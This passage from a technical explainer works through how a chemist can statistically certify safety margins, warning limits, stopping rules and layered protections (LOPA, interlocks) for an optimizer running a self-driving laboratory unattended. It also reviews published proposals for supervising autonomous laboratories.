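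The chemist does not know these risks, so she has to estimate them from runs under the safe policy. For each cap, she calculates the weights $w_i$ and checks whether

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i e_i + w_{\max}}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\max}} \le \alpha,$$

where $e_i$ is 1 for a violation. The term $w_{\max}$ treats the next, untested run as a violation with the largest possible weight. She starts with a very small cap, raises it step by step and keeps the last one before the first failure. If she tried every cap and took the largest that passed, she could skip over a failure to a riskier policy that passed by luck.

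With a cap of 1.2, the largest weight in the example is about 3.1. For a 2% target, she would need about 151 runs under the safe policy with no violations. The safe policy's risk is 0.65% per run, so the chance of no violations in 151 runs is only 37%. If there is a violation, she has to use a smaller cap or collect more runs.

The proven bound is also looser than the target. For violations that count as 0 or 1 and a target below 50%, Prinster and colleagues show that the average risk is at most

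$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,s,$$

where $s$ measures the average relative change in the cap when one calibration run replaces another. If $s$ is 5%, a 2% target becomes a bound of 6.9%. A rare violation can move the cap a lot in a small data set, so $s$ may well be larger. The exact weights are also too expensive to compute, and the method uses approximations to which the proof does not apply.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method with much higher tolerances. On three data sets where an algorithm chose its own training examples, the method kept the share of forbidden examples at the 20% target and made the final predictions more accurate on some of them. In a simulated problem modelled on the design of biological molecules, more than 80% of the proposed sequences were unusable without control. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better results than no control, probably because the search wasted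 fewer evaluations. A method that works at 20% or 60% may be impractical at 2%, where a laboratory has few violations to learn from.

For a chemist, the main restriction is that the new policy can only choose conditions that the safe policy might also choose, so one proven recipe is not enough as a safe policy. To approach the limit, she needs a record of deliberately varied runs, some of which already came close to it.

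### What can stand in for a violation

In the running example, a violation does no damage as long as the cooling works, so a laboratory with an operator present might accept a few. It can also stop a certification test at the first violation, so that a failed test produces only one. If the mixture could detonate, even one violation is unacceptable, and the evidence must come from something other than such a test.

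A simulator can produce any number of violations, and it also solves the problem that a campaign keeps refitting its model. Thind and colleagues point out that their certificate works for any fixed procedure whose output can be checked on a sample of cases. One case could be an entire campaign. The chemist would draw 149 simulated reactions with different activation energies, heats of reaction and sensor errors, run the complete campaign on each, and count the campaigns with a violation. If there are none, she has 95% confidence that at most 2% of such campaigns contain any violation, which is a stronger bound than 2% per experiment.

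She has still not shown that the real reaction resembles the simulated ones. If the simulator wrongly classifies a share $d$ of the optimizer's choices as safe, the real risk can exceed the simulated risk by up to $d$. Only real measurements can limit $d$, and they have to be made at the optimizer's choices, because the optimizer may favour conditions that the simulator wrongly classifies as safe. To show with 95% confidence that $d$ is at most 1%, she would need 299 such measurements without a single error of this kind. Comparing measured and simulated temperatures takes fewer runs, but it requires an assumption about the largest errors.

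Small-scale calorimetry uses the real chemistry. The chemist lets the optimizer choose a condition, prepares a few grams of the mixture with the composition it would have at the worst moment, and heats it in a closed cell that can withstand a runaway. A violation releases only a little heat, so she can observe as many violations as she has time for.

But part of that heat warms the cell. In the running example, the process operates at 80 °C, so a violation means a further rise of more than 70 °C. If the cell absorbs a third of the heat, a mixture with a true peak of 150 °C reaches only 127 °C in the test. She can correct for this by multiplying the measured rise by 1.5, but the correction misses a decomposition that starts at 145 °C, because the sample never gets that hot. To detect it, she would have to heat a separate sample past that temperature. The test also can't measure how much reactant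 accumulates in the large vessel, because that depends on the vessel's mixing and cooling. So it checks how much heat a given mixture releases, but not the prediction of which mixture the feed will produce.

A warning limit lets the chemist learn during the campaign. She might set it at 140 °C and count any measured peak above it as a violation when adjusting the margin. This gives her frequent feedback from the optimizer's actual choices while the true limit is still 10 °C away. The version of online calibration for noisy measurements already does this with its 144.3 °C threshold.

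The weak point is inferring the risk of violations from the rate of warnings. Suppose the margin settles where 10% of edge queries trigger a warning. The table shows the resulting risk of exceeding 150 °C for different error distributions, using Student's t with three degrees of freedom for the heavy tails.

| True errors | Warnings above 140 °C | Violations above 150 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 5 °C | 10% | 0.05% |
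| Bell curve, standard deviation 10 °C | 10% | 1.1% |
| Heavy tails, standard deviation 5 °C | 10% | 0.7% |
| Heavy tails, standard deviation 10 °C | 10% | 2.2% |

Violation rates can differ by a factor of more than 40 at the same warning rate. Still, when errors are twice as large as stated, the warning limit keeps the risk at the edge near 1%, compared with 15.9% for a fixed margin of two stated standard deviations, because larger errors cause more warnings and the margin widens. For a model whose errors are 5 °C as stated, the warning limit would put the edge at a predicted 133.6 °C, which reduces output by about 8 g per hour compared with the usual edge.

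None of the rows covers a sudden runaway. If the peak jumps from 138 to 200 °C between two neighbouring conditions, the campaign may have no warnings before its first violation. A warning limit is useful only if the peak rises gradually between 140 and 150 °C. The chemist can check this with calorimetry on separate samples.

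## Decide how many experiments may run unattended

A chemist who leaves a campaign running overnight needs to know the combined risk of all its queries. This has to be calculated from the per-query bound, and the result depends on how the safety model's errors on different queries are related.

### From one query to a campaign

If a campaign runs $N$ queries with independent errors, and each has a risk $p$ of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is $1 - (1-p)^N$, as with the ten solvents. For 50 edge queries at 2.3% each, that chance is 68%. If the true errors are 1.5 times as large as stated, the risk per edge query is 9.1%, and the chance of at least one violation rises to 99%.

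Suppose the chemist accepts a 10% chance of any violation. If the model is right, she can run four queries at an edge two standard deviations from the limit, about 78 at three, and more than 3,000 at four. If the true errors are twice as large as stated, she can run only zero, one and four, respectively. A campaign-wide bound such as SafeOpt's does not need converting from a per-query risk, because its $\delta$ already covers every query.

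The errors are rarely independent. With the bell-shaped kernel and a length scale of 10 °C, the errors at two conditions 5 °C apart, both far from any data, have a correlation of 0.88. A heat-flow sensor that reads low affects every run. Violations therefore tend to cluster, as the table shows for 50 edge queries that each have a 2.3% chance of violation.

| Errors of the 50 queries | Chance of any violation | Average number if there is any | Average number overall |
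|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 68% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Half of the variance shared | 30% | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Identical | 2.3% | 50 | 1.1 |

The expected number of unsafe experiments is 50 × 2.3% ≈ 1.1 whether or not the errors are related, because expected values add. Shared errors make it more likely that a campaign has no unsafe experiments, but they raise the average number in campaigns that have any.

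The table assumes that the chemist learns nothing during the campaign. If she measures the peak after each run, the first violation is a strong warning. With half of the variance shared, the next query after a violation has an 18% risk rather than 2.3%. If the laboratory runs many queries in parallel, or analyses them only the next morning, she gets this warning too late.

However the errors are related, the chemist can divide the permitted risk equally among the queries, as she did among the solvents. To keep the risk of a 50-query campaign below 1%, she can allow each query 0.02%. That requires a margin of about 3.5 standard deviations, which puts the edge at a predicted 132 °C and reduces output from 91 to 81 g per hour.

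### What a clean record is worth

The binomial bound used to certify a fixed margin also applies to a campaign's record. If $n$ independent queries produce no violations, the risk per query is at most $p$ with 95% confidence when $(1-p)^n \le 0.05$. Establishing a bound of 1% takes 299 queries without a violation, and 0.1% takes 2,995, or about four years at two experiments a day. Fifty queries without a violation only establish a bound of 5.8%. A single violation raises the number of queries needed for 1% from 299 to 473.

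Queries count only if the optimizer chose them under the proposed conditions, with the same acceptance rule and kind of reaction. If 250 of the 299 clean runs were cool, the remaining 49 edge queries support a risk bound of 5.9%, not 1%. Runs that a chemist picked by hand don't count either, even if they were close to the limit, because they weren't subject to the optimizer's bias toward points where the model's errors are optimistic.

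Shared errors weaken the evidence further. In the table above, a campaign with a 2.3% risk per query stays clean 32% of the time if the errors are independent, but 70% of the time if half of their variance is shared. If the chemist's thirty runs all use one sensor calibration, they test that calibration only once. For comparisons of laboratory systems, *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes resampling whole batches instead of single runs when runs share conditions. It also proposes reading an accident-free record together with how often the system faced a real challenge and how many hazardous actions it stopped.

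### When to stop a campaign

Counting violations is too slow to protect a campaign in progress, so the chemist needs a rule that responds to smaller errors. The rule uses the logged distances to the limit and the measured errors, and it tests queries at the edge separately from the rest.

Suppose the edge is at a predicted 127 °C and the warning limit is at 137 °C, two of the model's stated standard deviations higher. If the model is right, at most 2.3% of edge queries should cross the warning limit. Stopping at the first crossing would end half of all campaigns with a sound model within 30 edge queries. If the chemist instead stops at the third crossing in a block of 30, she stops about 3% of campaigns with a sound model and 88% of those where the errors are twice as large as stated. If she pooled these 30 queries with 70 cool ones, three crossings would give a rate of 3%, close to the expected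 2.3%.

A faster test uses the size of each error. Let $z_i$ be the measured error of edge query $i$ divided by the stated standard deviation. The score

$$S_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\tfrac{3}{8}z_i^2 - \ln 2\right)$$

is the logarithm of how much better doubled errors explain the data than errors of the stated size. A perfect prediction lowers the score by 0.7, an error of 10 °C raises it by 0.8, and an error of 15 °C raises it by 2.7. If the errors are independent and bell-shaped with the stated size, the chance that the score ever reaches 3 is at most 5%, however long the campaign lasts. If they are twice as large, the score rises by 0.8 per query on average, so it usually takes only about five queries to reach 3.

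A long series of accurate predictions pushes the score far below zero, so a later fault takes longer to detect because the score must first climb back up. Resetting the score to zero whenever it turns negative prevents this delay, but the 5% limit on false alarms then no longer holds.

An unattended campaign should stop immediately after a measured violation, a missing peak measurement, or an aborted run. The software also has to finish the calculation before it starts the next query.

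### From a violation to an accident

In the running example, a violation harms nobody as long as the cooling works. Process engineers' standard way to account for such conditions is layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). *LOPA*, a course description from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines it as a way to determine how likely a scenario is with the existing safeguards and to find any shortfall against a risk target. LOPA has been in general use since a textbook appeared in 2001, according to Process Improvement Institute's *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026).

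The calculation multiplies the yearly frequency of an initiating event, here a cooling failure, by the probability of each further condition for an accident, including the failure of every safeguard. The result is the frequency of the accident with the safeguards in place, which is then compared with a target frequency (Health and Safety Laboratory 2016, training slides).

Suppose the cooling fails once in ten years of continuous operation, the optimizer runs edge queries all year, and 1% of them are violations. The vessel also has an interlock, an automatic device that floods the mixture with cold solvent if it gets hotter than 95 °C, and this fails in one of 100 emergencies. An interlock that only stopped the feed would not help, because the reactant already in the vessel causes the peak. The accident frequency is

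$$0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 10^{-5} \text{ per year}.$$

A company might set a target of one in a million per year for an event that could kill someone on site. The frequency in the example is ten times higher. LOPA can turn this gap into a requirement for the interlock. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes how engineers express the missing risk reduction as a permitted probability of failure on demand. In the example, the interlock may fail at most once in 1,000 emergencies. If a stirrer failure or a power cut can cause the same accident, the chemist has to add up the frequencies from all these causes and compare the total with the target.

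A 1% bound per query falls far short of an industrial safety target. A laboratory that makes 500 queries a year, each with a 1% chance of a violation, would expect five violations. If each were a fatal accident, the frequency would be five million times the target. The cooling and the interlock have to provide almost all the protection, and the safety model reduces the risk by a factor of 100 at most.

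A risk that meets the target may still need to be reduced. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major-hazard sites, divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. Those in the middle region are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable. On that principle, a chemist whose calculation just meets the target should still fit a second safeguard if it is cheap.

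### When the layers share a fault

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. According to the slides from the Health and Safety Laboratory, the protection layers, the initiating event and any other conditions in the calculation must be independent of each other. An optimizer can break this requirement in several ways.

Interlock failures are most directly linked to violations when the interlock's settings come from the safety model. Suppose the chemist uses the predicted peak to decide how much cold solvent the interlock holds. In a violation, the peak is higher than predicted, so the interlock has too little solvent in the runs that need it most. If it fails in half of those runs instead of 1%, the accident frequency rises to one in 2,000 years, 50 times the calculated value. A sensor or heat capacity value shared by the model and the interlock can have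 the same effect.

Violations may also make cooling failures more likely. Fast feeds release more heat per minute, so a jacket that can cool a slow feed may be near capacity during an edge query. If the cooling is ten times as likely to fail during a violation as during an average run, the accident frequency is ten times as high.

Under HSE guidance on control systems, if the failure of an ordinary control system can place more demands on a safety system, the two should be independent and separate, and the designer should consider how often the control system fails. The optimizer and its safety model together are such a control system, because each optimistic error creates a run in which the interlock would have to act if cooling failed.

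In the running example, the chemist can make the interlock independent of any prediction of how much reactant has accumulated by sizing it for a full unreacted batch. Such a batch could heat itself from 80 to 230 °C whatever the feed rate, so the solvent must be able to absorb that much heat quickly enough. She still has to measure the heat of reaction separately for every new mixture.

### What proposals for self-driving laboratories require

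Several recent proposals set conditions for unattended work, but they were designed mainly for faults other than a safety model's errors at the edge of its estimated safe set. The perspective *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) compares self-driving laboratories with other autonomous technologies, such as cars, and calls for safeguards against accidents from near misses to catastrophic failures. *Safe-SDL* (2026) defines a permitted operating domain, simulates each command before execution, and adds a controller that corrects unsafe commands in real time. A laboratory can move from continuous human monitoring to bounded autonomy only after a series of incident-free operations, "typically hundreds". It returns to a lower level of autonomy after any incident or constraint violation, and the system requests human oversight when an operation nears the domain boundary.

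The paper does not discuss an optimizer that moves toward this boundary, and its rules work differently for one that does. If the hazard limit is active, nearly every useful query lies near the boundary, so the system would keep triggering human oversight. Meanwhile, the laboratory could gain more autonomy from hundreds of cool runs that don't test the model where the optimizer will use it. Even 300 clean runs at the edge would only support an upper bound of about 1% on the risk.

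The real-time controller adds no extra distance either. It changes a command only as much as the constraints require, so an optimizer that repeatedly requests values beyond a constraint ends up at the constraint. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of a planner that proposes adding all the catalyst at once. A simulation predicts a jump to 300 °C, and the planner switches to adding it over 30 minutes. This error is large enough for the simulation to catch, but a query with a predicted peak of 139 °C and a true peak of 151 °C would pass if the simulation had the same error as the safety model. The paper leaves empirical deployment results to future versions, but it recommends research on operating domains that expand with experience, with checks that the actual risk does not rise.

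In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), a simulation checks each run beforehand against the same kind of operating limits, such as vessel volumes, clearances, stirring speeds and incompatible chemicals. Most of these are known constraints, for which a prediction error matters much less than for a learned limit.

The framework of Zhang and colleagues blocks actions when the measured margin to a limit falls below a fixed value, and it keeps monitoring during waiting periods. This keeps experiments some distance from the limit, but the framework's example measures the current temperature. In the running example, the mixture stays near 80 °C during a violation, so the monitor would not detect the violation. The chemist would have to add the calculated peak after a cooling failure to the monitored quantities. The framework also leaves chemical hazards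 outside its specification to separate controls and human approval, and it has not yet been validated on hardware.

Robots that watch for accidents can also miss violations. *PREVENT* (Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) equips a mobile robot with cameras and gas sensors to detect spills and badly capped vials. The robot then continues, pauses for a second check, or waits for a person. In tests with simulated hazards, it missed none and raised no false alarms. But if a violation occurs while the cooling is working, nothing spills and no gas escapes, so these sensors would not detect it.

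The proposals differ on how much a person should approve. The review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* notes that small quantities limit the scale of most chemical incidents. It still recommends that responsible people approve all experimental plans and code, that nobody be able to change them afterwards, and that a supervisor be able to stop the experiment. But nobody can approve a list of conditions in advance, because an optimizer chooses query 20 only after receiving the result of query 19. The supervisor has to approve either each query as it comes or limits for the whole campaign.

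In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) tried the second option with an AI agent that chose which finished reaction samples to measure. A researcher approved the method, the permitted samples and the number of injections once, and could stop the agent at any time. During the longest period without a message from the researcher, 8 hours and 27 minutes, the agent submitted 13 samples. The software refused 12 of the agent's requests in the first 52 minutes of the campaign. The interface had no way to amend an approved limit, so when the researcher wanted more measurements, the change from 20 to 30 injections went directly into the campaign record, bypassing approval. This did little harm with a measuring budget, but approval would offer little protection if someone could change a hazard limit or a safety margin in the same way.

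Some facilities may rule out full autonomy. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) calls it an unacceptable operational risk for national facilities with many users, because failures are expensive and the experiments differ so much. The paper describes full autonomy as a reasonable goal for chemistry laboratories that run their own equipment.

### A worked decision

Suppose the chemist has the cooling and interlock from the LOPA example and a target of one accident in a million years. The interlock is independent of the safety model and fails in 1% of emergencies. She can then tolerate violations in 0.1% of unattended queries, because 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 is one in a million. If an operator with a separate alarm would prevent nine out of ten remaining accidents, she can tolerate violations in 1% of supervised queries.

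She has no measured errors near the limit yet, so she assumes they could be twice as large as the stated 5 °C. For a risk of 0.1%, the predicted temperature must be 31 °C below the limit, at 119 °C. For 1%, it must be 23 °C below, at about 127 °C. These temperatures correspond to 3 g/min and just under 4 g/min in the first section's table of feed rates.

| Query | Decision at the start | Evidence that would change it |
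|---|---|---|
| Tested solvent, predicted peak up to 119 °C | Runs unattended with the stopping rule | Any stop moves it to supervision until someone finds the cause |
| Tested solvent, 119 to 127 °C | Runs with an operator present | 30 edge queries with typical errors near 5 °C |
| Tested solvent, 127 to 140 °C | Needs individual approval and an operator | Accurate predictions at 127 °C, then at higher peaks |
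| New solvent or catalyst, or a process temperature outside the tested range | Needs individual approval and an operator | Calorimetry on the new mixture, then edge queries with it |
| Predicted peak above 140 °C | Does not run | A narrower confidence band that measurements at the edge support |

With doubled errors, a query at a predicted 135 °C has a 6.7% risk, well above the permitted 1%. The person who approves such a query should therefore have evidence that doesn't come from the safety model, such as a calculation from reaction kinetics or a calorimeter test of the mixture when it is most hazardous.

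Suppose the chemist supervises 30 queries that the optimizer chose at a predicted 127 °C, and their root-mean-square error is 5 °C. If the errors are independent and bell-shaped, she has 95% confidence that the true standard deviation is at most 6.4 °C. This bound would allow an unattended limit of 130 °C and a supervised limit of 135 °C. But she has no measurements beyond 127 °C, so she should raise the unattended limit only to 127 °C and collect the next 30 queries under supervision at up to 135 °C. Raising the unattended limit to 127 °C already increases unattended output from about 58 to 74 g per hour. She should spread the 30 queries over several process temperatures and sensor calibrations so that they don't all share the same error.

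Thirty queries are far fewer than the 2,995 needed to show a 0.1% risk by counting, so relying on them requires an assumption about the tails of the error distribution. If the errors follow Student's t with three degrees of freedom, the risk at 127 °C could be 0.4% instead of well below 0.1%, and the accident frequency would be four times the target.

Improving the interlock would solve this more easily than running more queries. If tests show that it fails only once in 1,000 emergencies, the chemist can tolerate violations in 1% of unattended queries. She could then run queries up to 127 °C unattended from the start, even with doubled errors. If she changes the reaction, sensor or acceptance rule, the evidence from earlier edge queries no longer applies, and the unattended limit goes back to 119 °C. If a new reaction has no calorimetry yet, every query needs supervision.
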